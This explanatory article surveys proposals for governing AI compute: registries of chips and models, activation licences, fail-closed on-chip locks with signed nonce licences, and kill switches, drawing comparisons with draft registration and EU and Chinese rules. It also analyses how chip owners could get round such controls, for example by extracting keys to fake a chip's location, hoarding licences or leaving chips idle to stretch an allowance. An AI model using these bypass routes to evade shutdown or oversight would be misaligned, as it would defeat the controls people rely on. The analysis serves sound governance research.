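# Central authorisation of AI compute and deployed AI systems: registration, activation licences and shutdown

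## What it means to separate registration from activation

Under central authorisation of AI, a government, a group of governments or a company decides which advanced chips and models may operate, and can later withdraw its permission. This involves two separate powers. Registration means recording that a chip, data centre, model or person exists and who is responsible for it. Activation means permitting the registered thing to operate, fully or within limits. An office can keep records without having the power to grant permission, and much of the dispute over AI control is about whether it should have both powers.

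### Chips, data centres and models

An AI model begins with a training run. Specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), process vast amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. A large run needs a cluster of thousands of connected chips, usually in one data centre. Few developers own one, and most rent chips from cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google (Sastry, Heim et al., *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

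When training ends, the model's weights are a file. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the top open-weight models, which anyone can download, at around one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but running one copy to get answers, which is called inference, takes only a few. Inference still uses most of the world's AI compute because so many people use the models at once.

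Most users don't have a copy of the model's weights. They use a chatbot or other software that sends requests over the internet to the provider's servers, which run the model and return the result. The provider can therefore refuse a customer, alter the model or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this with downloaded copies, because they run on hardware that somebody else controls.

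### Why regulators look to compute

The usual argument for regulating compute, which comes from Sastry and colleagues (2024), is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that data, algorithms and finished models are not.

Large clusters are hard to hide because they fill buildings up to the size of several football fields and draw enormous amounts of power. Only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. It is also easy to restrict access to them, since a chip busy with one customer's work cannot do another's, and whoever holds the chip can cut off its network or power. A published algorithm has neither property, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

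Quantifying compute is mostly counting and multiplying. A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, performs 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second if training keeps 40% of its capacity busy. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer takes on extra duties (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The cluster would reach that threshold in about 29 days. An official who knows only the number and type of chips can therefore calculate an upper limit on what their owner could have trained.

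Chip production is also easier to monitor because few factories make the most advanced AI chips. A single company, TSMC, makes the large majority of them, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds.

Parts of this case have weakened. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by between 3 and 60 times a year. At the lowest rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in three years. At the highest, it would in theory take three chips in two years. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that developers can also increase capability by using more computation at inference, which a threshold on training compute does not cover. Sastry and colleagues had already partly answered the first point, arguing that although the compute needed for a given capability falls, the most capable model of the day still tends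 to need the biggest clusters. If that holds, control of compute gives a regulator some influence over who reaches the frontier first, much less over who reaches the same capability a few years later, and less still over who runs a stolen or downloaded copy.

### Recording, permitting and stopping

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defines registration as a formal requirement to be known to a government agency to take part legally in a jurisdiction. Under her proposed registry for frontier models, developers would disclose in confidence the model's size, its training data, the tests they ran and the risks they know of, but the model would not have to meet any standard. Similarly, under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2011), registering a medical device maker "does not in any way denote approval of the establishment or its products", and a firm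 that uses its registration number to suggest otherwise is guilty of misbranding.

The words about taking part legally in Hadfield's definition make registration hard to separate from activation. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed making it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model. Hadfield points out that once customers must check the registry before they buy, suspending an entry can rapidly halt a model's deployment. The registry then works as an off-switch. In practice, an entry is a licence if the model or chip has to stop operating when the entry is removed, and only a registration if the owner just pays a fine and files the form again. To keep the two separate, the rules must bar officials from removing an entry in order to stop a model or chip, and must require a separate decision, with its own grounds,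 to stop it.

An activation licence can be legal or technical. Running machines without a legal licence is an offence, but they still work. A technical licence is a key that the machines need in order to run. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a security module that stops a chip from working without an up-to-date key from the manufacturer or a regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likens such keys to temporary passwords, each valid for a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity.

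A licence that needs renewal expires unless the authoriser reissues it. Revocation ends a permission early, so the order has to reach the machine or a person willing to act on it. That is a serious weakness if whoever holds the chip does not want to comply. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) observe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the owner controls what information reaches the device and can block any stop signal, and they conclude that refusing renewal is the only reliable remote off-switch.

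Shutdown is the physical or digital act of stopping a system, regardless of its registration or licence status. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, describes kill switches as systems for rapidly halting processes that people believe are contributing to an ongoing harm, like the emergency systems at refineries. The person with technical control of the switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. A cluster can be powered down in an emergency while its licence is still valid, and it can keep running after a regulator revokes the licence if nobody shuts it down.

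An official can check the register to see what AI compute and deployed systems exist and who owns them, and the activation licence to see whether each may run now. Whether anyone can stop them depends on the shutdown mechanism.

### One cluster, from factory to restart

Suppose the 10,000 chips above carry a licence lock, and that one office keeps the register while a different one authorises.

When the chips are first made, the manufacturer knows their serial numbers and the first buyer, but the government may know nothing about them. Each chip's lock starts with no permission stored, so the buyer owns 10,000 chips that cannot yet do useful work.

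To register the chips, the buyer, a cloud company, files their serial numbers, the data centre's address and the name of a responsible officer. The registrar then knows where the chips are and whom to call, but does not know what the company plans to run on them and cannot start or stop anything.

*Activated within limits.* The authoriser grants a licence for seven days' work, on condition that the company trains no model past 10^25 operations. The company may now serve customers. The lock enforces the seven-day limit, but the condition on training is a legal promise. Unless the chips can also check what they are computing, the authoriser does not know what the company is running and learns of a breach only from a report or an inspection.

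The company applies to renew its licence before the week ends, and the authoriser grants the renewal. A training run up to the legal limit would take 29 days, so it would need a fifth weekly licence to finish. The authoriser can ask questions at each renewal, but it still has to know what to ask.

When the authoriser suspends a company's activation, the register still lists the same chips, address and officer. Suspension begins when the authoriser learns of a forbidden training run and orders a halt. A compliant company stops within the hour. If the company ignores the order, the authoriser withholds the next licence and waits for the current one to expire. Customers lose their service, but any copy of the model on other hardware keeps running.

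Once the company satisfies the authoriser, it receives a new licence and its permission is restored. It still owns the chips and has the weights on its disks, so it can resume quickly. If the authoriser had revoked the permission permanently, the chips would have stayed on the register, owned by the company but idle.

### What silence does

The lock in this example means that nothing runs on the cluster without permission, whereas most computing today runs unless someone stops it. The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026, for example, acted on systems already in service. The two designs look almost the same to an observer as long as the authoriser keeps sending messages and the operator obeys them. If a message fails to arrive, the locked cluster cannot run, but a system that needs no permission keeps running.

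| Event | Runs unless stopped | Runs only if permitted, on a seven-day licence |
|---|---|---|
| The authoriser orders a halt and the operator obeys | Stops at once | Stops at once |
| The operator blocks or ignores the order | Keeps running | Stops when the licence runs out |
| A network fault cuts off the authoriser for three days | Keeps running | Keeps running if three days of permission remain |
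| The fault lasts a month | Keeps running | Stops within seven days |
| The authoriser permanently loses its signing keys | Keeps running, with no central way to stop it | Stops within seven days and stays off |

Engineers call the left-hand design fail-open and the right-hand one fail-closed. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chooses fail-closed because no one can reliably send an "off" message to chips that are in an unknown location, shielded and disconnected from the internet. His circuits hold a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. Each valid licence raises the allowance, each operation lowers it, and the chip halts when it runs out. He suggests guarding against network failure with licences that last for days, and with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback.

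A longer licence lets a cluster run through longer outages, but it also delays any shutdown the authoriser wants to enforce. If the company tops up every day to seven days' work, the cluster always has at least six days' work left. It can therefore keep running through a six-day outage, but also for at least six days after the authoriser has decided that it should stop. In Petrie's design, the allowance also resets to zero at power-on, so a brief power cut during a network outage would leave the cluster unable to restart, however much permission it had a minute earlier.

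The two designs are also at different stages. Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms for readiness, and classed a cloud provider's power to cut off a customer as deployable now and off-switches built into chips as still needing research and development. A legislature could therefore already require permission by law, but it could not yet rely on chips to enforce that requirement.

### Three aims that conflict

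People want central authorisation for different reasons, and a design that serves one of them well tends to serve another badly.

One aim is to control how fast AI scales. The authoriser would release more compute as safety work catches up and withhold it when it does not. Frequent renewals and tight limits suit this aim. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a finite budget of operations, so that governments or international bodies can pause large-scale development by declining to refill it. Sastry and colleagues discuss several ways to set the pace, but concede that society rarely gives policymakers that power over a whole technical field.

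Another concern is continuity of service. A hospital that relies on the cluster wants long licences and a system that keeps running through outages, lost keys and slow officials. Both also give a defiant operator more time to keep running.

The last is to limit the authoriser's power, since an authoriser that can stop a dangerous training run can also stop a rival's or a critic's. Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline ruleset that would let a chip whose licence has lapsed still do small-scale or pre-approved work. This would also help the hospital. But the authoriser could not reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole might stay open for the life of the chip. A model approved as safe might also turn out to be unsafe.

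Control over activation can be shared among several parties. Sastry and colleagues describe a scheme in which a large run begins only after every party has signed. This prevents any one party from acting alone, but it also gives each of them a veto. If renewals need the same signatures, any party can shut the cluster down by not signing.

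## Registers of compute, models and people

The power a register gives the office that keeps it depends on what it records and what happens to owners who are not on it. Governments have little experience registering chips, only a few years' experience registering AI models, and far more registering people. The United States, for example, has kept a register for a military draft for most of the time since 1973 without drafting anyone.

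### Chips and where they are

A chip registry would track each advanced chip from manufacture to disposal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that manufacturers register every chip above a set performance threshold when they make it, and that a central record hold its owner, each transfer, its location and its declared purpose. Auditors would visit large data centres routinely, and sometimes without warning. Ansari rates such a registry as feasible in the near term and likens it to nuclear material accountancy, in which inspectors check a state's declared stocks against what they find on site.

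Inspectors could start registering chips at once, without waiting for new hardware, by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The paper favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because several modest data centres can now share one training run, and partly because so few companies make the chips. The first count matters most because inspectors only have to account for movements after it, and any chips smuggled away beforehand would be missing from the register.

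A chip could also report its own location. A trusted server sends it a random number that is used only once, the chip signs the number with a private key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look more distant, but cannot make it look closer. Using several servers in different places narrows down the area. Scher and Thiergart note that the private key is the weak point, because anyone who extracts it can answer from a machine in a permitted country while the chip works somewhere else.

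Tang and Tran (2026) report in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country some of its chips are running in, and that Nvidia stresses it cannot use the software to disable a chip. Early demonstrations of location checks were accurate to a few hundred miles. That is enough to detect a chip on the wrong continent, but near a border it would flag some lawful chips and miss some diverted ones. The specialists Tang and Tran consulted valued location checks mainly as a way for an overstretched export office to decide which chips to investigate first.

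Barnett suggests that governments could require new chips to securely attest to their location to function. The measurement would be the same as in Nvidia's software, but a chip that failed the check would stop working. A location check is therefore part of a register if a failure alerts an official, and an activation licence if a failure turns off the chip. A firmware update might be enough to change one into the other.

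### Reports triggered by training compute

Officials cannot tell from a chip registry what the chips are computing. Rules that require developers to declare large training runs fill part of that gap.

The United States had such a rule for 15 months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, and to disclose their cybersecurity and risk management practices (Rahman, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). The 10,000-chip cluster described earlier would need about 289 days to reach the higher threshold. Developers could proceed without waiting for a response to their reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the reporting requirement. California's SB 53 now uses the same 10^26 threshold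 for rules on transparency and incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million.

The European Union put its notification duty in a statute, the AI Act, which is harder to undo. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10^25 training operations, or after it becomes clear that the model will. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of such models since August 2026. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, it puts the model on a public list, and the developer must test the model's safety, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

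Notifying the Commission does not delay a model's launch. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but only under a separate article with its own procedure. A developer whose only breach is late notice faces a fine, and the model keeps running. The European duty to notify is therefore a register in the sense used here.

Both rules depend on developers reporting their own training runs truthfully. A chip registry would give officials the chip count they need to check on a developer that does not report.

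### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice this covers public chatbots. Companies that build or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China are exempt.

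In practice, a generative AI service in China can open to the public only after officials accept its filing, although on paper the filing looks like a record. Chinese administrative law distinguishes a filing (*bei'an*) from a licence (*xuke*), and the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, from which the Measures take their procedure, let a company file up to ten working days after its service begins. For generative AI, the company first submits documents on its training data and safety tests to the regulator's local office. Officials review the documents and test the model before accepting the filing. Under a 2024 technical standard, applicants are to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of the sampled answers are acceptable. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services. Apps that only call a model already on the list go through a lighter local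 procedure.

A filing requirement is in effect a licence if a company has to wait for its filing to be accepted before launch and an official can refuse it on the merits. Waiting alone is not enough. If officials had to accept every complete form within a week, a company would have to file before launch, but nobody could use the filing to keep its model off the market. China's filing meets both conditions, because a company that fails the tests does not get an entry, and without one it cannot lawfully offer its chatbot to the public. The European notice meets neither condition.

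China's system shows that a government can review hundreds of models before launch. It is poor evidence of how registration would work without the power to refuse a model, because China's regulator has that power and companies prepare their applications with it in mind.

### A draft register without a draft

US law requires nearly all men aged 18 to 25 to register with the Selective Service System, a federal agency that would run a military draft. The agency stores about 80 million records and had about 124 full-time staff in 2021 (Congressional Research Service, *The Selective Service System and Draft Registration*, 2021). It cannot draft the men it lists, because the statute bars the induction of anyone after 1 July 1973, apart from men whose earlier deferments have run out (reproduced in Justia, *2023 U.S. Code*, 2023). The agency states that it will supply personnel from the register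 only if the President and Congress authorise it.

In *What to Do with the Selective Service System?*, Rostker, who ran the agency when registration resumed in 1980, describes conscription as a pipeline with a spigot at the end. Congress ended the draft in 1973 but still had to decide how much of the process to keep running. The government can stop before registration, after it, or after officials have examined each man and classified him as fit or exempt. The further along men are in the process, the sooner they reach the army once Congress restarts the draft.

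President Gerald Ford suspended draft registration on his own authority in 1975, and Jimmy Carter restored it by proclamation in 1980 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, though he needed money from Congress to carry it out. Neither president had the authority to resume the draft itself. Of the examples here, this one separates registration from activation most clearly in law, because a different body holds each power and the agency that keeps the list has no discretion over its use.

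The defence act of December 2025 makes draft registration automatic and would let the agency draw on existing government databases, as Roll Call's *Automatic draft registration recruiting tweaks included in NDAA* (2025) explained. The change is due to take effect on 18 December 2026. The agency sent a rule to the White House for review in March and withdrew it in July without explanation. It had not replaced the rule by November, according to El Cronista's *Automatic draft registration is set to start next month*, so men must still register themselves. The bar on induction remains, and a draft would still need a new act of Congress.

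### Auditors and AI company staff

California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, requires a state agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits covered by the act. They must pay an annual fee, disclose specified information and follow rules on independence. The agency can investigate violations and remove auditors from the registry (official summary in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered officials to speed up the act's implementation (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

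The summary mentions no examination of competence, so joining the registry may be easy. An auditor who is removed from it loses the right to do covered work. Registration is therefore a licence to practise, but it gives the state no direct control over whether any AI model runs.

Few proposals would register the staff of AI companies or require them to hold security clearances. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) includes personnel security in the second phase of a plan for regulating frontier models, but the measures it details protect buildings, computers and model weights. It does not set out a register of people qualified to start a training run or release a model. A government can restrict staff without such a register, as the US did when its June 2026 order cut off foreign employees.

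Export rules come closer to a register, though they list customers. Since January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. Tang and Tran write that a licence requires the seller to identify downstream users, disclose who may use the chips remotely and prevent unauthorised remote access. They doubt that US officials can check any of this reliably once the chips are in China.

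### Is registration a harmless first step?

The case for starting with registers rests on three claims. The first is that a register gives the government no power over what it lists, which is true in law but misleading in practice. The second is that a register lets the government act faster in an emergency, which is plausible for chips, but registers of people have a poor record of this. The third is that a register can remain only a register, which depends almost entirely on how legislators write the statute.

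A register of chips makes it easier for a government to seize them under powers it already has. Most governments have such powers, including search warrants, sanctions and emergency requisition, and these are much easier to use with an address and a list of serial numbers. An owner who fears confiscation therefore has good reason to object to a register, even if being listed doesn't authorise seizure and the registrar can't confiscate anything.

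One reply is that the largest sites are already visible to satellites and to anyone monitoring the power grid, as Rahman notes. But the objection still applies to smaller owners, about whom the government knows much less.

 

Some specialists in Tang and Tran's working group observed that if a developer can split a sensitive job among ten clusters, the threshold may have to be ten times lower to catch it. Cloud companies would then have to log more activity and compare accounts, and most of those affected would be academics, start-ups and ordinary firms. Others in the group expected a well-set threshold to affect only the most expensive clusters.

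A complete register could also leak, giving thieves, saboteurs and foreign armed forces the location, owner and declared purpose of every important cluster. Satellites reveal only the location. The registrar can reduce the damage from a leak by collecting less. On-chip checks, for example, can confirm a chip's general location without giving an address. But inspectors need the address to count chips, so collecting less also makes the register less useful.

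**Speed in an emergency.** Selective Service is the best test of this claim, and it gained little speed from standing registration. In 1997 the agency estimated that without continuous registration the first draftees would arrive 217 days after mobilisation, 24 days later than the required 193. Rostker, who ran the agency in 1980, thinks even this overstates the benefit. That year the agency was sending the first forms to data entry within four weeks of the go-ahead. By late August it had collected about 3.6 million, which he put at 93% of the eligible men. In 2015, after decades of continuous registration, only 73% were registering on time.

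Other steps in the draft caused the real delays. Draft boards had to hear claims for exemption, doctors had to examine recruits, and government auditors found in 1983 that the army could take in only about half the people it needed to start training within 180 days. Entries also go out of date as people move house. According to Hasbrouck, Rostker told a national commission in 2019 that the database was too incomplete and inaccurate for an enforceable draft.

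Starting a register early is worth more for chips than it was for conscripts. Most men came forward when the government asked, and it had other records for finding them. But a company that expects a shutdown order has a motive to move or hide its chips, and each resale makes them harder to trace. Barnett argues that selling chips to many small buyers now would make them much harder to control later. The lesson about bottlenecks still applies, since even a perfect list of chips saves little time if officials have no working way to stop them.

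The list will also be imperfect. Rahman warns that developers could spread training over clusters too small to register, and recommends thresholds that count memory as well as processing speed. Compulsory registration helps against hidden chips only if someone finds them, but an unlisted chip is then a violation in itself, and inspectors don't have to prove what it was computing.

A register can exist for decades without leading to the measure its opponents feared. In 1979 some officials in the Carter administration opposed draft registration as a "slippery slope" to peacetime conscription. Registration resumed the next year, and no draft has followed in 46 years. In 2004 the House of Representatives rejected a bill to restore conscription by 402 votes to 2.

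Congress created earlier draft registers together with the power to draft the people on them. In 1917 the government was able to register men on 5 June and hold the first draft lottery on 20 July because one act of Congress had authorised both. In 1950 Congress ordered a special registration of doctors, dentists and related specialists, and the same law allowed the government to draft them. Congress has withheld the power to draft from the present register, and any member who voted to restore it would have to answer to millions of families. A vote to let officials switch off chips would directly affect far fewer people, although the chips' owners are rich and can lobby.

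Even the present register has acquired uses beyond the draft. Congress made registration a condition of federal student aid in 1982 and of most federal jobs in 1985, so a man who had not registered could be refused a job even though no draft was in force. The Friends Committee on National Legislation's *Automatic Draft Registration* (2026) describes the latest change as "entrenchment" and calls for Congress to repeal the system. An AI register could acquire further uses in the same way if, for example, banks, insurers or government buyers began to require an entry.

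Some advocates of AI registers also openly plan further controls. Belfield proposes starting with notice of large training runs, which could develop into compulsory risk assessments and eventually into approval before training begins. Companies that refused to take part could lose access to advanced chips. His proposed international agreement on chips begins with a registry and adds on-chip controls in its third phase. He presents this as increasing oversight in proportion to the risk. Readers may well agree with him, but supporters of the whole plan can't also assure chip owners that registration will lead no further.

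A legislature that wants only a register can borrow from the draft law and require a new act before anyone uses the register to stop a chip or model, but it cannot prevent a later legislature from passing such an act.

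## Chips that run only with a current licence

A government with a register and the legal power to shut down a cluster still needs a way to stop the chips if their owner refuses. One proposal is to build the activation licence into the chip, so that the chip stops working when the licence expires. Researchers have published several designs since 2024, which differ mainly in where they place the lock. Its location largely determines how soon manufacturers could ship it and how hard it would be for a determined owner to bypass.

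### Why a licence is hard to forge

Petrie and colleagues prefer an expiring licence to a stop signal because the owner can block a signal. The owner could still try to forge a licence, but digital signatures make that very hard. The authoriser signs each licence with a private key, which is a secret number, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key cannot produce signatures, so reading it out of the chip doesn't help an owner forge a licence. In Petrie's 2025 design, the factory builds the public key permanently into the circuit so that nobody can later replace it with their own. An owner without the private key would have to break the signature method itself. Quantum computers might one day make that possible, so Petrie recommends that each chip use several different methods.

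Papers on these chips often call the scheme "offline licensing" because the chip needs no internet connection. The owner of an isolated data centre can carry licence requests out and licences in on a storage device. A cluster in a shielded bunker therefore depends on the authoriser as much as one in a public cloud does.

### From request to countdown

The chip in Petrie's 2025 design counts down its usage allowance as it works. Topping up the allowance takes four steps:

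1. A circuit on the chip generates a nonce, in this case a random number 128 bits long.
2. The owner sends the nonce to the authoriser by any convenient route.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The chip checks the signature against its built-in public key and checks that the nonce matches. If both checks succeed, it adds the licensed amount to the allowance.

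Without the nonce, an owner could save one licence and enter it again every week. The chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is negligible. Petrie assumes 36 trillion earlier licences, which makes the chance 36 × 10^12 divided by 2^128, or about 1 in 10^25.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations and data sent to memory as possible measures of the allowance. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, chose clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can count them and the count closely tracks how long the chip has been in use. This kind of licence can turn a chip on or off, but it can't distinguish a forbidden training run from a weather forecast, because the count doesn't show what the chip computed. Licences that set compute budgets need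 more elaborate meters.

A chip without a licence could slow down instead of stopping completely. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND under which an unlicensed GPU would fall back to 1% of its normal performance. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would still have the processing power of 100 licensed ones. Since a few GPUs can run one copy of a frontier model, that might be enough to keep a small service going.

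### Two licence cycles on one chip

Petrie's 2024 paper includes a sample licence for 10^15 clock cycles. A hypothetical chip running continuously at 1.65 billion cycles a second would use that up in about 606,000 seconds, or seven days. In this example, the chip uses the nonce protocol, and its owner applies for each new licence a day before the old one runs out.

| Day | Event | Work left |
|---|---|---|
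| 0 | The chip powers on and generates nonce A. The authoriser signs a licence for it. | 0, then 7 days |
| 6 | The chip generates nonce B. The authoriser renews. | 1 day, then 8 days |
| 13 | The chip generates nonce C. The authoriser refuses. | 1 day |
| 14 | The allowance reaches zero and the chip halts. | 0 |

After the refusal on day 13, the owner has one day's work left and no good way to get more. Entering the first licence again fails because it is valid for nonce A and the chip now requires nonce C. Changing the numbers in an old licence invalidates its signature. Restarting the chip resets the allowance to zero, so the owner would lose the last day too.

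The owner could, however, save the licence's allowance for later by leaving the chip powered on but idle, because the allowance falls only when the chip computes. A "seven-day licence" of this kind covers seven days of computation, so it would last a fortnight on a chip that is busy half the time. If the authoriser refused to renew the licence, the chip would take that much longer to stop. Enforcing a calendar deadline requires a clock that the owner cannot turn back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes accurate timekeeping among the requirements for its design.

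Halting does not damage the chip. If the authoriser decides on day 20 to license it again, the chip generates a new nonce and resumes work under the new licence.

### Hardware that companies already license

Manufacturers already sell hardware with some of its parts locked. IBM ships servers with dormant processor cores and memory that customers can turn on temporarily with activation codes. Like Petrie's meter, the code for one such scheme measures use instead of calendar time. According to IBM's *Utility Capacity on Demand enablement code*, it lasts for 365 days of powered-on time, and the management console shows warnings during the last 30.

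Nvidia licenses software that lets virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware) use its GPUs. According to Nvidia's *Client Licensing User Guide*, an unlicensed virtual machine starts with its GPU at full capability, but performance drops after 20 minutes and again after 24 hours. Petrie's lock is stricter, allowing no work until a licence arrives.

Chip papers usually cite Intel On Demand as the precedent. It let customers activate extra features on some server processors, either with a one-time licence or by paying for metered use. TechSpot reported that Intel archived the project's public code on 10 November 2025 and no longer plans to support it, but Ansari still described it as commercially viable in April 2026.

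These products show that licence checks on hardware work when the customer cooperates. Most of the checks control only extra capacity or features, so the machine still works after a licence lapses. Buyers who bypass a check also risk losing their contracts and technical support. An AI company that expects a shutdown order, or a smuggler with stolen chips, has much more reason to try to defeat the check.

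### The CNAS security module

The January 2024 CNAS report was an early proposal for licensing AI chips in this way. It proposed a security module for every high-performance data centre chip, which would check that the chip had current firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence.

The firmware check matters almost as much as the licence. When someone finds a flaw in the lock, the manufacturer can issue a corrected version, which owners have to install to keep their chips running. Without the check, an owner who disliked the lock could keep using the faulty version.

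CNAS argued that much of the necessary circuitry already exists. Apple uses similar features to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Commercial chips mainly lack protection against a well-resourced attacker who has the chip in hand. CNAS estimated that leading firms could add this protection with 18 months to four years of work. It suggested using an early firmware lock in the meantime on chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling. Later chips would show visible signs of tampering, and the chips after those would resist it.

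CNAS also pointed out that a government could require the hardware now and leave it unused until needed. Restarting the American military draft would take a new act of Congress, but CNAS envisaged changing the rules on chips through software updates. Limits on the government's use of the dormant hardware would therefore depend on the law governing those updates.

### A firmware lock for existing chips

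In a 2024 paper, Petrie worked out the simplest version of the licence in detail. Manufacturers could deliver it as a firmware update, including to chips they had already sold. This version normally doesn't use nonces. Each licence contains the chip's device number, a permitted number of clock cycles and a serial number. When the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, the firmware looks in memory for a licence with the right device number, a valid signature and a higher serial number than any it has used. If it finds one, it records the new serial number, adds the permitted cycles to the meter and lets the chip run.

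The update relies on security features that the chip must already have. Petrie rated these as most important:

- **Firmware verification.** The chip starts only if its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, so an owner cannot install a version without the lock.
- **Rollback protection.** The chip rejects older firmware, including genuine versions that the manufacturer released before it added the lock.
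- **Protected memory.** The chip can permanently record its device number and the licences it has used, and the owner cannot rewrite the record.

Duplicate meters, tamper evidence and signed reports from the chip about its own condition would help, but he considered them less important.

Nvidia's documentation for the H100, a widely used AI chip, describes firmware verification and rollback protection. Petrie inferred that the chip must have protected memory, because rollback protection needs somewhere to store the minimum version number. He could not establish how much of that memory was free, but guessed that it was tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence permanently uses up one bit, 100 free bits would last five years only if each licence covered about 18 days. Five years of weekly licences would need about 260 bits. A chip without enough memory could instead request permission with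 a new random number each time it starts, much as in the 2025 protocol.

Storing licences in advance spares owners an interruption at each renewal, but it lets them hoard licences and keep running the chip after the authoriser has stopped issuing more. Petrie suggests that before issuing new licences, regulators demand a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its old ones. Nonces largely prevent hoarding, since nobody can sign a licence until the chip has generated that licence's nonce. The authoriser still has to avoid signing so often that a large allowance builds up.

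Petrie estimated that a first working version would take three months and a more robust one six, and that the system could be deployed within a year. He thought this was probably simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its graphics cards in 2021, because the licence firmware does not have to detect what kind of work the chip is doing.

Existing owners would also have to install the update. Petrie's suggestions include requiring it by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment for future purchases under export rules. A signed report of each chip's firmware version, produced by the chip itself, could then prove that the update was installed. An owner willing to forgo new chips and repairs could still decline the update, at least where no law required it.

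### Thousands of locks on one chip

A firmware lock depends on a few checks, and defeating one might be enough to unlock the chip. Petrie's 2025 design therefore spreads thousands of "security blocks" across the chip. Each block generates its own nonces, checks its own licences and keeps its own allowance. It also performs a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. If its allowance runs out, that part stops and the chip's computation goes wrong. An owner would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them.

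The blocks would take up little space. The largest part of each is the signature checker, for which Petrie uses a published circuit of about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that circuit needs 36,000 transistors, and he allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

This estimate is based on published component sizes, since Petrie did not build a block. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors barely enough once designers add circuits to protect each block against physical attack. But even if each block were three times as large, 10,000 of them would occupy only 1.5% of the chip, so chip area is unlikely to decide whether the design is practical. Fitting thousands of blocks into a crowded layout could be harder, and it needs substantial work from the companies that design the chips.

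Renewal also involves sending more data. Petrie estimates that the nonces from one chip take up about 10 kilobytes, so a 10,000-chip cluster would send out about 100 megabytes at each renewal. He notes that operators of isolated data centres may worry that somebody could hide stolen data in those messages. The risk is greater for small secrets than for models, because leaking a one-terabyte model this way would take 10,000 renewals.

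Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block, so that a flaw in one method does not unlock the whole chip. In one kind, which uses no cryptography, the factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy. Each nonce picks out 50 of them, and a valid licence must contain those bits. With roughly monthly renewals, about 100 licences over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits, half the total. A forger who had recorded them all would know about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request and have to guess the rest, which could take 2^25, or about 34 million, attempts. If the block enforces a one-second wait between attempts, forging a single licence could take about a year.

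### A processor that enforces rules

Petrie's locks control whether a chip runs. FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantees") is a more ambitious design that could also control what the chip runs. It places a general-purpose "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything outside it, and seals the two together in a protective enclosure. The guarantee processor can examine the instructions and data that pass through it and apply any rules written into its firmware.

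Petrie and colleagues describe licences for all use of a chip, for very large training runs only, or for one particular run. Licensing is one of many rules the guarantee processor could enforce. It could also block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months, which would keep the rules current. The processor would accept an update only if enough of the designated parties had approved it, and choosing those parties is a political question.

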